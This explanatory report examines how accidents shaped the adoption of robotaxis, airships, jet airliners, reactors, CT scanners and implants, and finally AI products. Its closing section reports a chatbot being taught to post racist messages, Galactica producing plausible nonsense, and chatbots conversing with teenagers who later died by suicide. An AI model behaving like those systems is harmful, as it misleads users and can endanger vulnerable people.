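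General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and did not mention the crash. This explanation has some merit, since Cruise had lost about $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, before it lost its permits. But the market had become more competitive partly because Cruise had spent a year off the road while Waymo grew. GM might eventually have given up anyway, but the crash and the cover-up probably made it give up sooner.

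### Public fear

AAA has asked drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

| Survey | Share of drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

*American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (Insurance Journal, 2018) reported that the share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars rose by ten percentage points between December 2017 and April 2018. With samples of about 1,000 people, the rise is too large to attribute to chance. Herzberg's death, the obvious explanation, may not be the only cause, because a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in California five days after her. According to *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, AAA blamed recent accidents in general,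 and its respondents may not have distinguished a driver-assistance system from a car meant to drive itself.

After both deaths, the share of drivers who were afraid was ten percentage points higher than in December 2017 but five points lower than in early 2017, so the choice of baseline matters as much here as it did for gene therapy trials. The crash's true effect was larger than ten points if fear would otherwise have kept falling, and smaller if the December figure was unusually low.

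The later figures are harder to compare with the early ones. Reports of the first survey refer to a "self-driving car", while those from 2018 and 2019 refer to a "fully self-driving" vehicle, which may sound more alarming. AAA later gave more prominence to drivers who were unsure, who made up nearly a third of the total in 2021. Some of the fall from 71% to 54% therefore probably reflects how AAA asked the question and reported the answers. In the 2025 survey, 61% were afraid, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust the car, according to InsideEVs.

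Cruise's crash had no visible effect on the series. Fear rose by 13 points between 2022 and early 2023, more than it had after Herzberg's death, but that was months before the crash. By early 2024, a few months after California suspended Cruise, it had fallen slightly. Someone who compared only 2022 and 2024 would see an 11-point rise and might easily attribute it to Cruise.

Americans remained wary of self-driving cars in 2026. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% said in a February survey that they would be uncomfortable riding in one. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years, but more comfortable with automated trains. People can be wary without a famous local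 crash, however. Britain has had nothing like the Uber or Cruise crash, yet Britons were the most nervous in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

Widespread distrust hardly constrains a service that is still small. In 2025, 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car. That is about 30 million people, many more than Waymo's fleet could carry. Distrust will matter more if companies need the reluctant majority as customers, or if that majority persuades politicians to act against self-driving cars.

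### Companies, test miles and money

Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the day after Herzberg's death. Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later, and in May 2018 the company closed its Arizona operation. It resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, the Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and software that no longer delayed braking in an emergency. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. But a year later the company was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

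Even after the crash, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed in April 2019 to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit. In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. By then the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's main business and the company needed to reduce its losses, so the crash is only one of several likely reasons for the sale.

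Other companies barely slowed down. Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia paused their road tests, but Waymo kept driving, and nine days after Herzberg's death it announced a plan to buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars. Investors promised Cruise $5 billion that year, with $2.25 billion from SoftBank's fund in May and $2.75 billion from Honda in October.

In December 2018 Waymo began a paid taxi service, with safety drivers, in four Phoenix suburbs that included Tempe. Some residents held Uber's crash against Waymo. Police in neighbouring Chandler recorded about 20 attacks on its vans over two years, and one man who had pointed a gun at a van told officers that he hated the cars and that Uber had killed someone. This is the kind of spillover seen in the experiments on algorithms, but it did not stop the service.

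California requires companies to report how many miles they drive in tests. Test cars covered about half a million miles there in 2017, more than two million in 2018 and nearly three million in 2019. The total fell in 2020, during the pandemic, reached about nine million in 2023, then halved to about 4.5 million in 2024. Cruise's absence explains part of the 2024 fall. The figures also exclude the miles that Waymo's taxis drive commercially, so a company's reported miles can fall when it moves from testing to commercial service. The 2024 fall is therefore not clear evidence of a backlash after the Cruise crash.

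### Laws that stalled and laws that passed

In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from setting their own rules for how self-driving cars perform, and let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 cars a year that did not meet every existing safety standard. A similar bill passed a Senate committee the next month. Several Democratic senators were holding it up before Herzberg died because they wanted stronger safety rules and objected to contracts that would prevent injured passengers from suing. Her death gave them a powerful example. The bill expired at the end of 2018, and attempts to revive it over the next six years also failed.

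The crash may therefore have helped stop the bill, but the bill's failure did not delay robotaxis much. Companies could already test and operate under state law. They needed the federal exemption mainly for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, and Waymo's cars had both.

The NTSB thought that weak oversight had contributed to the Uber crash. At the time, companies did not have to send NHTSA a report on how they kept their testing safe, and the agency did not evaluate the reports it received. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make these reports compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona approve companies' safety plans before allowing tests. It criticised Arizona for having done nothing to improve its oversight since the crash.

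In June 2021, more than three years after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot had given the agency at least as strong a reason to act as her death. The order did not slow anyone's testing, but it had a large effect on Cruise, which had to file a written account of its accident and committed a crime by omitting that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The order also produced public data that a company with few serious crashes could use as evidence that its cars were safe. In 2025 NHTSA loosened the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report many crashes and no longer requiring reports of some minor ones.

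San Francisco tried to use Cruise's suspension against the whole industry. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission had allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. On the day the DMV suspended Cruise, the city attorney again asked the commission to reverse that decision (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023), but it did not. In February 2024, the month a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to a Waymo taxi, the commission put Waymo's application to expand into Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco on hold for further review. It approved the expansion on 1 March. If Cruise's conduct contributed to the hold, it delayed Waymo by a few weeks at most.

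### A harder problem than the companies promised

Robotaxis arrived years later than promised. When Waymo announced its Jaguars in March 2018, it said they could provide up to a million rides a day once they were all in service, which it expected within a few years. More than eight years later, Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, estimates that Waymo provides perhaps four million rides a month, or about 130,000 a day. Cruise planned to start a taxi service in 2019 but did not begin charging for driverless rides until 2022.

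No finished cars were waiting for permission or passengers, which suggests that public or political reaction to Herzberg's death did not cause this delay. Waymo had Arizona's permission and willing customers, but it kept safety drivers in most of its taxis until 2020 because the technology still needed them. Uber was much further behind. The New York Times reported soon after the crash that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to drive 13 miles between interventions by the operator, while Waymo's in California averaged about 5,600. Companies define interventions differently, but that could not plausibly explain such a large gap.

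Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in October 2022 without having had a famous crash. Ford said that profitable driverless cars on a large scale were still a long way off. Investors can evidently lose patience with a difficult technology even without a fatal crash.

The crash could still have contributed to the delay in a way that is very hard to detect. Engineers at Waymo and Cruise knew what had happened to Uber, and may have waited longer before removing safety drivers. If so, that delay came from caution inside the companies, and some of that caution probably prevented other accidents. But it can't account for most of the gap between a million rides a day and 130,000.

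### Waymo after Cruise

Waymo's growth since Cruise's crash in October 2023 is a better test, because by then driverless taxis worked well enough that a backlash could have stopped their spread. A forecast Waymo made beforehand also gives an unusually good estimate of how much it would have grown without the crash. In May 2023, Waymo said that it was giving the public more than 10,000 rides a week and expected to give ten times as many by the summer of 2024. In August 2024, it announced that it had reached 100,000.

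| Date | Waymo rides a week, according to the company |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 |
| February 2026 | 400,000 |

Waymo's forecast is an imperfect baseline, since the company might have chosen a target it could easily beat. But if Cruise's crash had frightened away many passengers or led regulators to refuse permits, Waymo would have had trouble meeting a target it set before the crash.

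Robotaxi services kept growing in 2026. Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September, about 357,000 a week and its highest monthly total there, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That month it also opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, after tens of thousands of people had signed up, bringing its total to 14 cities by one count (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Competitors have entered the market too. Tesla started a service in Austin in 2025, and Amazon's Zoox started one in Las Vegas the same year.

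Rides in California, however, were sluggish over the summer of 2026, and Hubbard points out that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. All taxis drive some empty miles between customers, but a rising share could mean that the company is adding cars faster than riders. In a University of Southern California survey that spring, only 5% of Los Angeles County residents had recently used a driverless taxi, and most doubted that the taxis were safe (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). Distrust may be starting to limit the number of riders where cars are plentiful, though price, habit and owning a car could have the same effect.

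Waymo's safety record has probably helped it. By September 2025 its taxis had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had about 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data, and the gap is too large for reasonable changes to the method to remove. The record is weaker evidence about deaths, because these are rare. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so human drivers would be expected to have only one or two fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's taxis have covered.

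Waymo has also had failures. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses, and later that month a power cut in San Francisco left many of its cars blocking streets. On 23 January 2026 one of its taxis hit a pupil near a school in Santa Monica. The NTSB reports that the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. Waymo said it had contacted NHTSA on the day of the crash. Waymo kept its permits, and in early February investors put $16 billion into the company. The injury was much less severe than in Cruise's crash, so the two cases don't prove that candour explains the different outcomes, but Waymo gave regulators no reason to suspend it for misleading them.

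Cruise's crash may nevertheless have delayed the adoption of robotaxis by taking Cruise's cars off the road. Suppose that Cruise had been giving as many rides as Waymo in October 2023 and would have grown at the same pace. Total use would then have been twice Waymo's alone, so the delay in reaching any given level of use is the time Waymo took to double its rides. That was about five months in 2023 and 2024, and a year between February 2025 and February 2026. These figures are probably too high, because some of Cruise's customers switched to Waymo and GM might have stopped funding Cruise anyway. But a delay of several months is plausible even if the crash did not reduce public trust in robotaxis.

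Herzberg's death clearly produced two of the four outcomes set out at the start, a dip in opinion and a long pause at one firm. It may also have slowed self-driving cars as a whole a little by making other firms more careful, but nobody has shown that it did. Cruise's crash led one firm to abandon robotaxis and probably delayed self-driving cars as a whole by some months because fewer robotaxis were available. It caused no measurable dip in national opinion. Neither crash came close to making the country give up the technology.

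### The Xiaomi crash in China

China's best-known crash involved driver assistance. On 29 March 2025, three university students died when their Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province. The car had been driving itself at 116 km/h, using a system the driver was supposed to supervise, when it detected roadworks and issued a warning. The driver took over, but seconds later the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h and caught fire.

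The government reacted within weeks, and its rules applied to every manufacturer. In April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in about 60 companies and told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance and not to test unfinished features on customers. It also tightened control over software updates to cars already on the road. In September it published draft safety standards for driver assistance, including checks that the driver is paying attention. It planned to make the standards compulsory from 2027.

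Neither the crash nor the rules caused a lasting fall in demand, even for Xiaomi. The company's shares dropped at first, but in June it took 289,000 orders for its next model within an hour, and it delivered about three times as many cars in 2025 as in 2024. Most buyers presumably wanted the car for reasons other than its driver assistance, which they could leave off, so we can infer little from its sales about how many people kept using it.

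Driverless taxi services also kept growing. Apollo Go, run by the internet company Baidu, gave about 1.4 million rides in the first quarter of 2025 and 3.1 million in the third. In December the ministry approved the first two car models in China allowed to drive themselves in limited conditions without constant supervision. Chinese officials seem to have treated the crash as a problem of drivers trusting a Level 2 system too much, and to have regulated that problem without turning against automation. Buyers who no longer mistake driver assistance for a driverless car may also be less likely to blame one for the other's failures.

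### Did caution pay?

Waymo lost little from its rivals' carelessness and may well have gained overall. Uber's crash brought Waymo some hostility and Cruise's brought it extra scrutiny, but each crash also removed or weakened a major competitor. After October 2023, anyone in San Francisco who wanted a driverless taxi had to use Waymo. Cruise's engineers were looking for jobs, and investors who still believed in robotaxis had fewer companies to choose from.

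California's permit system contributed to this result. Each company needs its own permits, so the DMV could take Cruise off the road without affecting other companies. If the state could only have allowed or banned all driverless cars, it might have stopped Waymo too.

Within a week of Herzberg's death, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, tried to set the company apart by saying he was confident that its technology could have handled the same situation. In the experiments on spillover, telling people that two algorithms had little in common removed most of the effect. Krafcik's claim was harder to check than the statement in those experiments, and AAA's survey the next month suggests that it did not reassure the public as a whole. Regulators and investors, who had more information, continued to treat the companies differently.

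Waymo needed money as well as caution. Its parent company, Alphabet, was one of the richest in the world and could fund years of testing, whereas Argo ran out of backers before it had a product to sell. A careful company benefits from a careless rival's crash only if it survives long enough to build its own safety record and regulators can tell the two companies apart.

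## What accidents did to aircraft, reactors, scanners and implants

### Airships

The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on 6 May 1937. The fire killed 35 of the 97 people on board and one man on the ground. Germany's other passenger airship, the *Graf Zeppelin*, returned from Brazil two days later and never carried paying passengers again. Michael Wooldridge's phrase "dead technology" therefore fairly describes passenger airships after the fire.

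But by then Germany was the only country still running them. Britain had given up after its R101 crashed in France in October 1930, killing 48 people. The US Navy lost the *Akron* in 1933, with 73 deaths, and the *Macon* in 1935. Both American ships used helium, which doesn't burn, and both came down in storms, so hydrogen was only one of the problems with large airships.

The *Hindenburg*'s designers had wanted helium, but the United States had nearly all the world's supply and restricted exports. After the fire, Congress relaxed the restrictions, and the Zeppelin company prepared its next ship for helium. But after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the US Interior Secretary, Harold Ickes, refused to release the gas. The new ship flew on hydrogen without paying passengers, and Germany scrapped it in 1940.

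Aeroplanes would soon have taken the airships' passengers even without the *Hindenburg* fire. The *Hindenburg* took two to three days to cross the Atlantic. In June 1939 Pan American began carrying passengers from New York to Lisbon in flying boats, which took about a day. The war that broke out in Europe that September would also have ended a German service to America. The fire therefore probably ended passenger airship service little more than two years early. Other kinds of airship stayed in use, and the US Navy flew more than 100 small helium ones on patrol during the Second World War.

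### The Comet

Britain's de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952 and flew about 50% faster than its propeller-driven rivals. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline BOAC grounded its Comets, modified them without knowing the cause, and resumed flights in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

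Government engineers then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal at the corner of an opening in the cabin's skin. Other manufacturers faced the same danger, because every jet that flies high needs a pressurised cabin. But they could read the findings and design against it.

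Airlines still ordered jets after the crashes. Boeing's prototype first flew in July 1954, three months after the Naples crash. In October 1955, Pan American ordered 45 jets from Boeing and Douglas. A redesigned Comet began the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, and the Boeing 707 followed three weeks later with room for about twice as many passengers. De Havilland built just over 100 Comets of all types, while Boeing sold about 1,000 of the 707 and its smaller version.

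De Havilland might have lost its lead anyway. The original Comet had only 36 seats and couldn't cross the Atlantic without stopping, and Boeing had committed to a jet in 1952, before either crash. But without the crashes, de Havilland would have had four years to sell larger versions with no Western competitor.

Outside the Soviet bloc, which had a jet airliner from 1956, airlines flew no scheduled passenger jets for more than four years after the Comet crashes. But few people had flown on the early Comets, and mass jet travel required larger aircraft, which the crashes hardly delayed.

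### American reactors before Three Mile Island

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 42 orders in 1973 and 28 in 1974. In the second half of 1974, utilities also postponed about half of all their nuclear projects because their finances were worsening and they expected less demand, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in a blog post, describe orders before the accident as a "tiny trickle". The last order came in 1978, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

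Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then slowed to about 3% after the oil shocks. Utilities usually aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times. In 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until 1984. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which was especially hard on reactors because they cost so much to build.

The accident could still have led utilities to abandon plants that were under construction. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, calculate that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident and 60% came after. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, think the 60% deserves more attention. They count 32 reactors that utilities abandoned during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident.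 This is better evidence of an effect than the lack of new orders, although interest rates peaked and surplus capacity was large in the same years.

Poberejsky and Gex also use synthetic control, with other countries as the comparison, and conclude that the United States could have had 200 more reactors today without the accident. That is hard to believe. It would mean roughly 300 working reactors, but utilities had ordered only 246 by the end of 1974 and very few after that. They would have had to finish every reactor they had ever ordered and then order dozens more, when they already had too much capacity. The estimate probably includes the effects of an American slump that began five years before the accident.

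### Chernobyl

The evidence that Chernobyl slowed reactor building is stronger. In *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, Csereklyei (2013) studied the capacity under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. This measure reflects decisions by governments and utilities much sooner than the number of working plants does. She found no worldwide effect from Three Mile Island. She did find one from Chernobyl, but in some regions it wore off after ten to thirty years. Italy, for example, closed all its plants after a referendum in 1987, while Finland halted its plans and then started building again in 2005. She also cites a 2012 study by Fuhrmann that found a substantial effect from both accidents, so the result for Three Mile Island depends on the method.

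To estimate how many reactors were lost, Makarin and colleagues compared the average yearly change in the number of working reactors before and after Chernobyl in 34 countries with nuclear programmes, allowing for permanent differences between countries. Growth fell by 0.3 reactors per country per year. Over 34 countries and 38 years, that gives 389 missing reactors, nearly as many as the 441 that operate worldwide.

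This figure is very uncertain. Allowing each country its own long-run trend doubles the estimated fall to 0.6 a year, which by the same multiplication would mean almost 800 missing reactors. Both estimates compare the periods before and after Chernobyl, so they also include the effects of anything else that changed around 1986. A similar extrapolation puts 173 of the missing reactors in the United States. But American utilities had ordered no reactors in the eight years before the accident, so it could have prevented that many only if there would otherwise have been an enormous revival in orders.

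The slowdown occurred in democracies, at 0.7 reactors per country per year in the simplest version of the analysis, with no change elsewhere. Makarin and colleagues suggest that coal, oil and gas interests used Chernobyl against a competitor. Political donations by American fossil fuel companies rose by about 40% relative to other firms' in the election cycle of the accident, although that estimate is only marginally significant. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more fossil fuel money voted against nuclear power more often, a pattern that did not exist before the accident.

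The British evidence is more persuasive about motives. After Chernobyl, MPs sponsored by miners' unions began giving many more speeches against nuclear power, while MPs sponsored by other unions did not. The miners' MPs also didn't start talking more about health or clean air, as they might have if Chernobyl had simply made them more worried about safety. But Parliament rarely voted on nuclear matters, so the speeches may have had little effect. An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, reports that democracies with large fossil fuel reserves slowed more than others, which also fits the lobbying explanation.

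### Did safety rules make reactors too expensive?

The rules that follow an accident can do lasting damage to a technology. Makarin and colleagues describe regulators who add requirements when a plant is half built, which forces the owner to redo finished work. The expected cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, while recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. Rules account for only part of that difference, which also reflects wages, experience and how many reactors each country builds.

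Koomey and Hultman accept that the rules adopted after Three Mile Island raised costs and delayed plants then under construction. But costs were already rising quickly, partly because companies had started building some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Some of the new rules addressed real dangers, and the money spent on those was a necessary part of the cost of a safe reactor.

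Opposition can raise costs even without an accident. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. If everything were more expensive to build in those states, coal plants should have cost more there too. Many environmentalists in the 1970s preferred coal to nuclear power, so the pattern is consistent with local opponents making reactors more expensive.

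### CT scanners

A CT (computed tomography) scanner combines X-rays from many angles into cross-sections of the body. A chest CT delivers about 350 times the radiation of an ordinary chest X-ray. In October 2009 Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose during brain scans. Staff had changed a scanner's settings a year earlier to get a better view of blood flow. The New York Times ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. The FDA learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals, but concluded that the manufacturers, GE and Toshiba, had broken no rules.

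Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, studied how manufacturers responded. They used difference-in-differences to compare American patent applications for radiation-based diagnostic equipment from 2005 to 2015 in eight categories concerned with radiation safety and 132 concerned with other features. If safety patents had followed the same course as the others, each safety category would have averaged 1.63 applications a year from 2010. The actual average was 1.78 higher, an increase of about 110%.

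Manufacturers may have moved engineers from image quality to safety, which would reduce research in the comparison group and exaggerate the increase in safety research. Galasso and Luo therefore tried MRI and ultrasound machines, and separately medical implants, as comparison groups and found increases of 56% to 87%. When they also left out every company that patented both radiation equipment and implants, the increase was 36%, so safety research clearly grew but may not have doubled.

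Some of the new features were simple, such as alarms for unusually high doses. Others used iterative reconstruction, a different way of building the image in which the computer starts with a guess and corrects it repeatedly. This can cut the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known of the method since the 1970s but shelved it because it took 45 minutes to produce one slice of an image, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. After 2010, about half of new CT systems offered it. Faster computers would probably have brought it back eventually, but manufacturers told the researchers that they invested heavily in it after the accidents.

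Meanwhile, doctors ordered fewer scans. Among Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, the number of high-radiation procedures fell by about 20% relative to procedures with little or no radiation, and had not recovered by 2017. The fall was steeper in California and Alabama, the two states with hospitals in the FDA's investigation, which suggests that the accidents contributed to it.

The true fall may be smaller than 20%. In 2011 American billing rules introduced a single code for scans of the abdomen and pelvis, which had previously used two. Galasso and Luo kept only codes that existed throughout 2005–2017, so their data may omit some scans that patients still received. A separate survey of patients of all ages, which avoids this problem, found that the average number of CT scans in 2012–2017 was about 10% below the 2011 peak.

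Even a real fall in use may have been good for patients. In surveys before the accidents, about three-quarters of radiologists and emergency doctors underestimated the dose from a CT scan. Only a quarter of doctors did so in a 2012 survey. Some of the scans they stopped ordering were probably not worth the radiation. Hospitals were still interested in the technology, and became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner, compared with a chest X-ray machine. GE, whose scanners were involved in the Los Angeles accidents, was one of the first two companies to sell the low-dose method.

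### Medical implants

In the 1980s many American surgeons used a jaw implant made by a company called Vitek. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont, whose total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. Surgeons then found that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing many lawsuits. Patients filed 651 suits against DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

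Suppliers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants. DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. Companies that made pacemakers and heart valves therefore lost their suppliers because of problems with jaw and breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

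In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) measured the effect on new implants by comparing patent applications for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants. After Vitek's bankruptcy, each category of implant averaged 0.56 fewer applications a year than the expected 1.54, a shortfall of 36%. By 1995, as more suppliers withdrew, the shortfall was about four times as large as in 1990.

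American implant companies' patenting fell significantly even compared with that of foreign implant makers, who sold to the same American patients but could more easily buy materials abroad. That points to the suppliers as the cause, because any general fear of implants among patients might have discouraged foreign inventors too. DuPont and other polymer makers, for whom implants were a negligible market, went on patenting polymers as before.

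In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protected suppliers from such suits if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years after the law. It did not rise above its earlier trend to make up for the shortfall, which suggests that most of the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo call this part of their analysis illustrative because they didn't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes.

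They estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the benefit of keeping any dangerous devices from patients. Patents also don't measure adoption. Surgeons could keep fitting existing hip implants and pacemakers while companies invented fewer new ones, and the study doesn't count how many patients received an implant.

### What decided the outcomes

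Five conditions might explain why these failures ended so differently. In the table, a gatekeeper is a person or organisation whose refusal can prevent many others from using a technology.

| Technology | Ready substitute | Few gatekeepers | Fault shared by the class | Fault fixable | Benefits users already felt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airships | Aeroplanes, soon | Yes | Yes | Only with helium | By few people | Passenger service ended |
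| Jet airliners | Slower aircraft | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | One firm lost its lead |
| Reactors | Coal and gas | Yes | Mostly not, for Chernobyl | Largely | Hard to notice | Slower building in many countries |
| CT scanners | For some scans | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer scans, safer machines |
| Implants | Often none | Yes | No | Not by other makers | Yes | Fewer inventions for years |

It made surprisingly little difference whether every product of a type shared the fault. Only the Soviet Union and its allies used Chernobyl's type of reactor, and engineers modified the remaining ones afterwards, but Western countries still stopped building reactors of different designs. Most implants had no fault, but their makers still lost suppliers. High doses were a weakness of every CT scanner, yet the industry came out of the scandal with better products.

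Accidents set a technology back more when the people choosing had a substitute that was about as good for them. Electricity from coal works the same as electricity from a reactor, so households noticed no difference when a utility chose coal. Airlines could go back to propeller aircraft after the Comet crashes, but those were slower. Doctors could send some patients for an MRI instead of a CT scan, but an MRI takes more than half an hour, while a CT scan takes seconds.

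Jets and scanners clearly benefited from having faults that engineers could fix. One reason comes from Galasso and Luo's theoretical model of the scanner market, in which fear of a product makes buyers pay more for safety. This increases innovation overall if existing products are much less safe than they could be, and reduces it if they are already close to the limit. Scanner makers already had a low-dose method available. In *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, published by Brookings, Galasso and Luo add that lawsuits are most likely to discourage innovation when damages are exceptionally high, safer designs are scarce or courts are unpredictable. But a known remedy is useless if someone else controls it, as the Zeppelin company found with helium.

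What gatekeepers stood to lose by refusing a technology explains its fate better than how many gatekeepers there were. The British government grounded the Comet as completely as Ickes grounded the Zeppelin, but it wanted a British jet industry and paid for the tests that found the fault. Ickes gave up nothing his country needed, and DuPont gave up a few thousand dollars of business. Patients who needed a better heart valve had a great deal to lose, but they had no say in whether DuPont sold the material. Benefits to users seem to protect a technology only when the users, or people who answer to them, make the decision.

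Some of the earlier cases fit this explanation. After Sarepta stopped supplying its gene therapy in 2025, the FDA let it resume within about a week for patients who could still walk. These patients had few alternatives. In 1999 there was no successful gene therapy for patients to demand back. The robotaxi case adds a factor that isn't in the table. A gatekeeper that can refuse one company at a time, as California did with Cruise, does much less harm to the technology as a whole.

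These five cases are not a proper test. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of them. No two of the technologies differ in just one condition, so we can't tell which condition made the difference. The results are also in different units: passengers, aircraft sold, reactors, scans and patents. And anyone who already knows the five outcomes can find an explanation that fits them all. The best evidence comes from a change within one case. The 1998 law removed the suppliers' reason to refuse but left the implants unchanged.

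The implant crisis of the 1990s looks unusual when compared with a larger sample. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced a total of 37 mass lawsuits. The sued companies introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected category during the litigation, which typically lasted about seven years. Their competitors also introduced fewer products in that category, but the drop was smaller. Product introductions recovered soon after the cases ended, and they did not decline in other categories, even those with very similar technology.

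## What AI failures have done to AI adoption so far

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged the records of three public databases, which rely heavily on news reports, and counted 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Over the same period, chatbots went from a curiosity to something more than a billion people use. Ordinary visible failures evidently haven't stalled AI adoption, but a few of the worst ones might have slowed it.

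### Tay and Galactica

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and some of them taught it to post racist messages. Microsoft took it down within a day and apologised. No law followed, and the company released a more cautious chatbot, Zo, that December. Hardly anyone depended on chatbots in 2016, so Tay's failure could not have reduced their use much.

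Meta's public demonstration of Galactica lasted three days in November 2022. Galactica was a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and then writes its own, and Meta offered it as a tool for working with scientific knowledge. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) explain in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that it produced alarmingly plausible nonsense. The team paused the demonstration on 17 November but still let researchers request the models, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

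OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days later. ChatGPT also made things up, but it had 100 million users within two months, so Galactica's failure can't have delayed the public's use of chatbots by much. The two may have fared differently partly because Meta had promised more. It offered Galactica to scientists, for whom invented references are close to useless, while OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a free experiment for people to play with.

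Companies quite often withdraw a single product after a failure. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of publicly reported failures of software built on language models, found that about 20% of the cases that damaged the operator's reputation had severe consequences for the operator, which often took the system offline. One example is Google's AI Overviews, the automatic summaries above search results, which in May 2024 included advice to put glue on pizza. Google cut back the summaries for a while, but by July 2025 it reported that they had two billion monthly users.

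### The deaths of young users

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October, and other families later sued it too. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI over his death.

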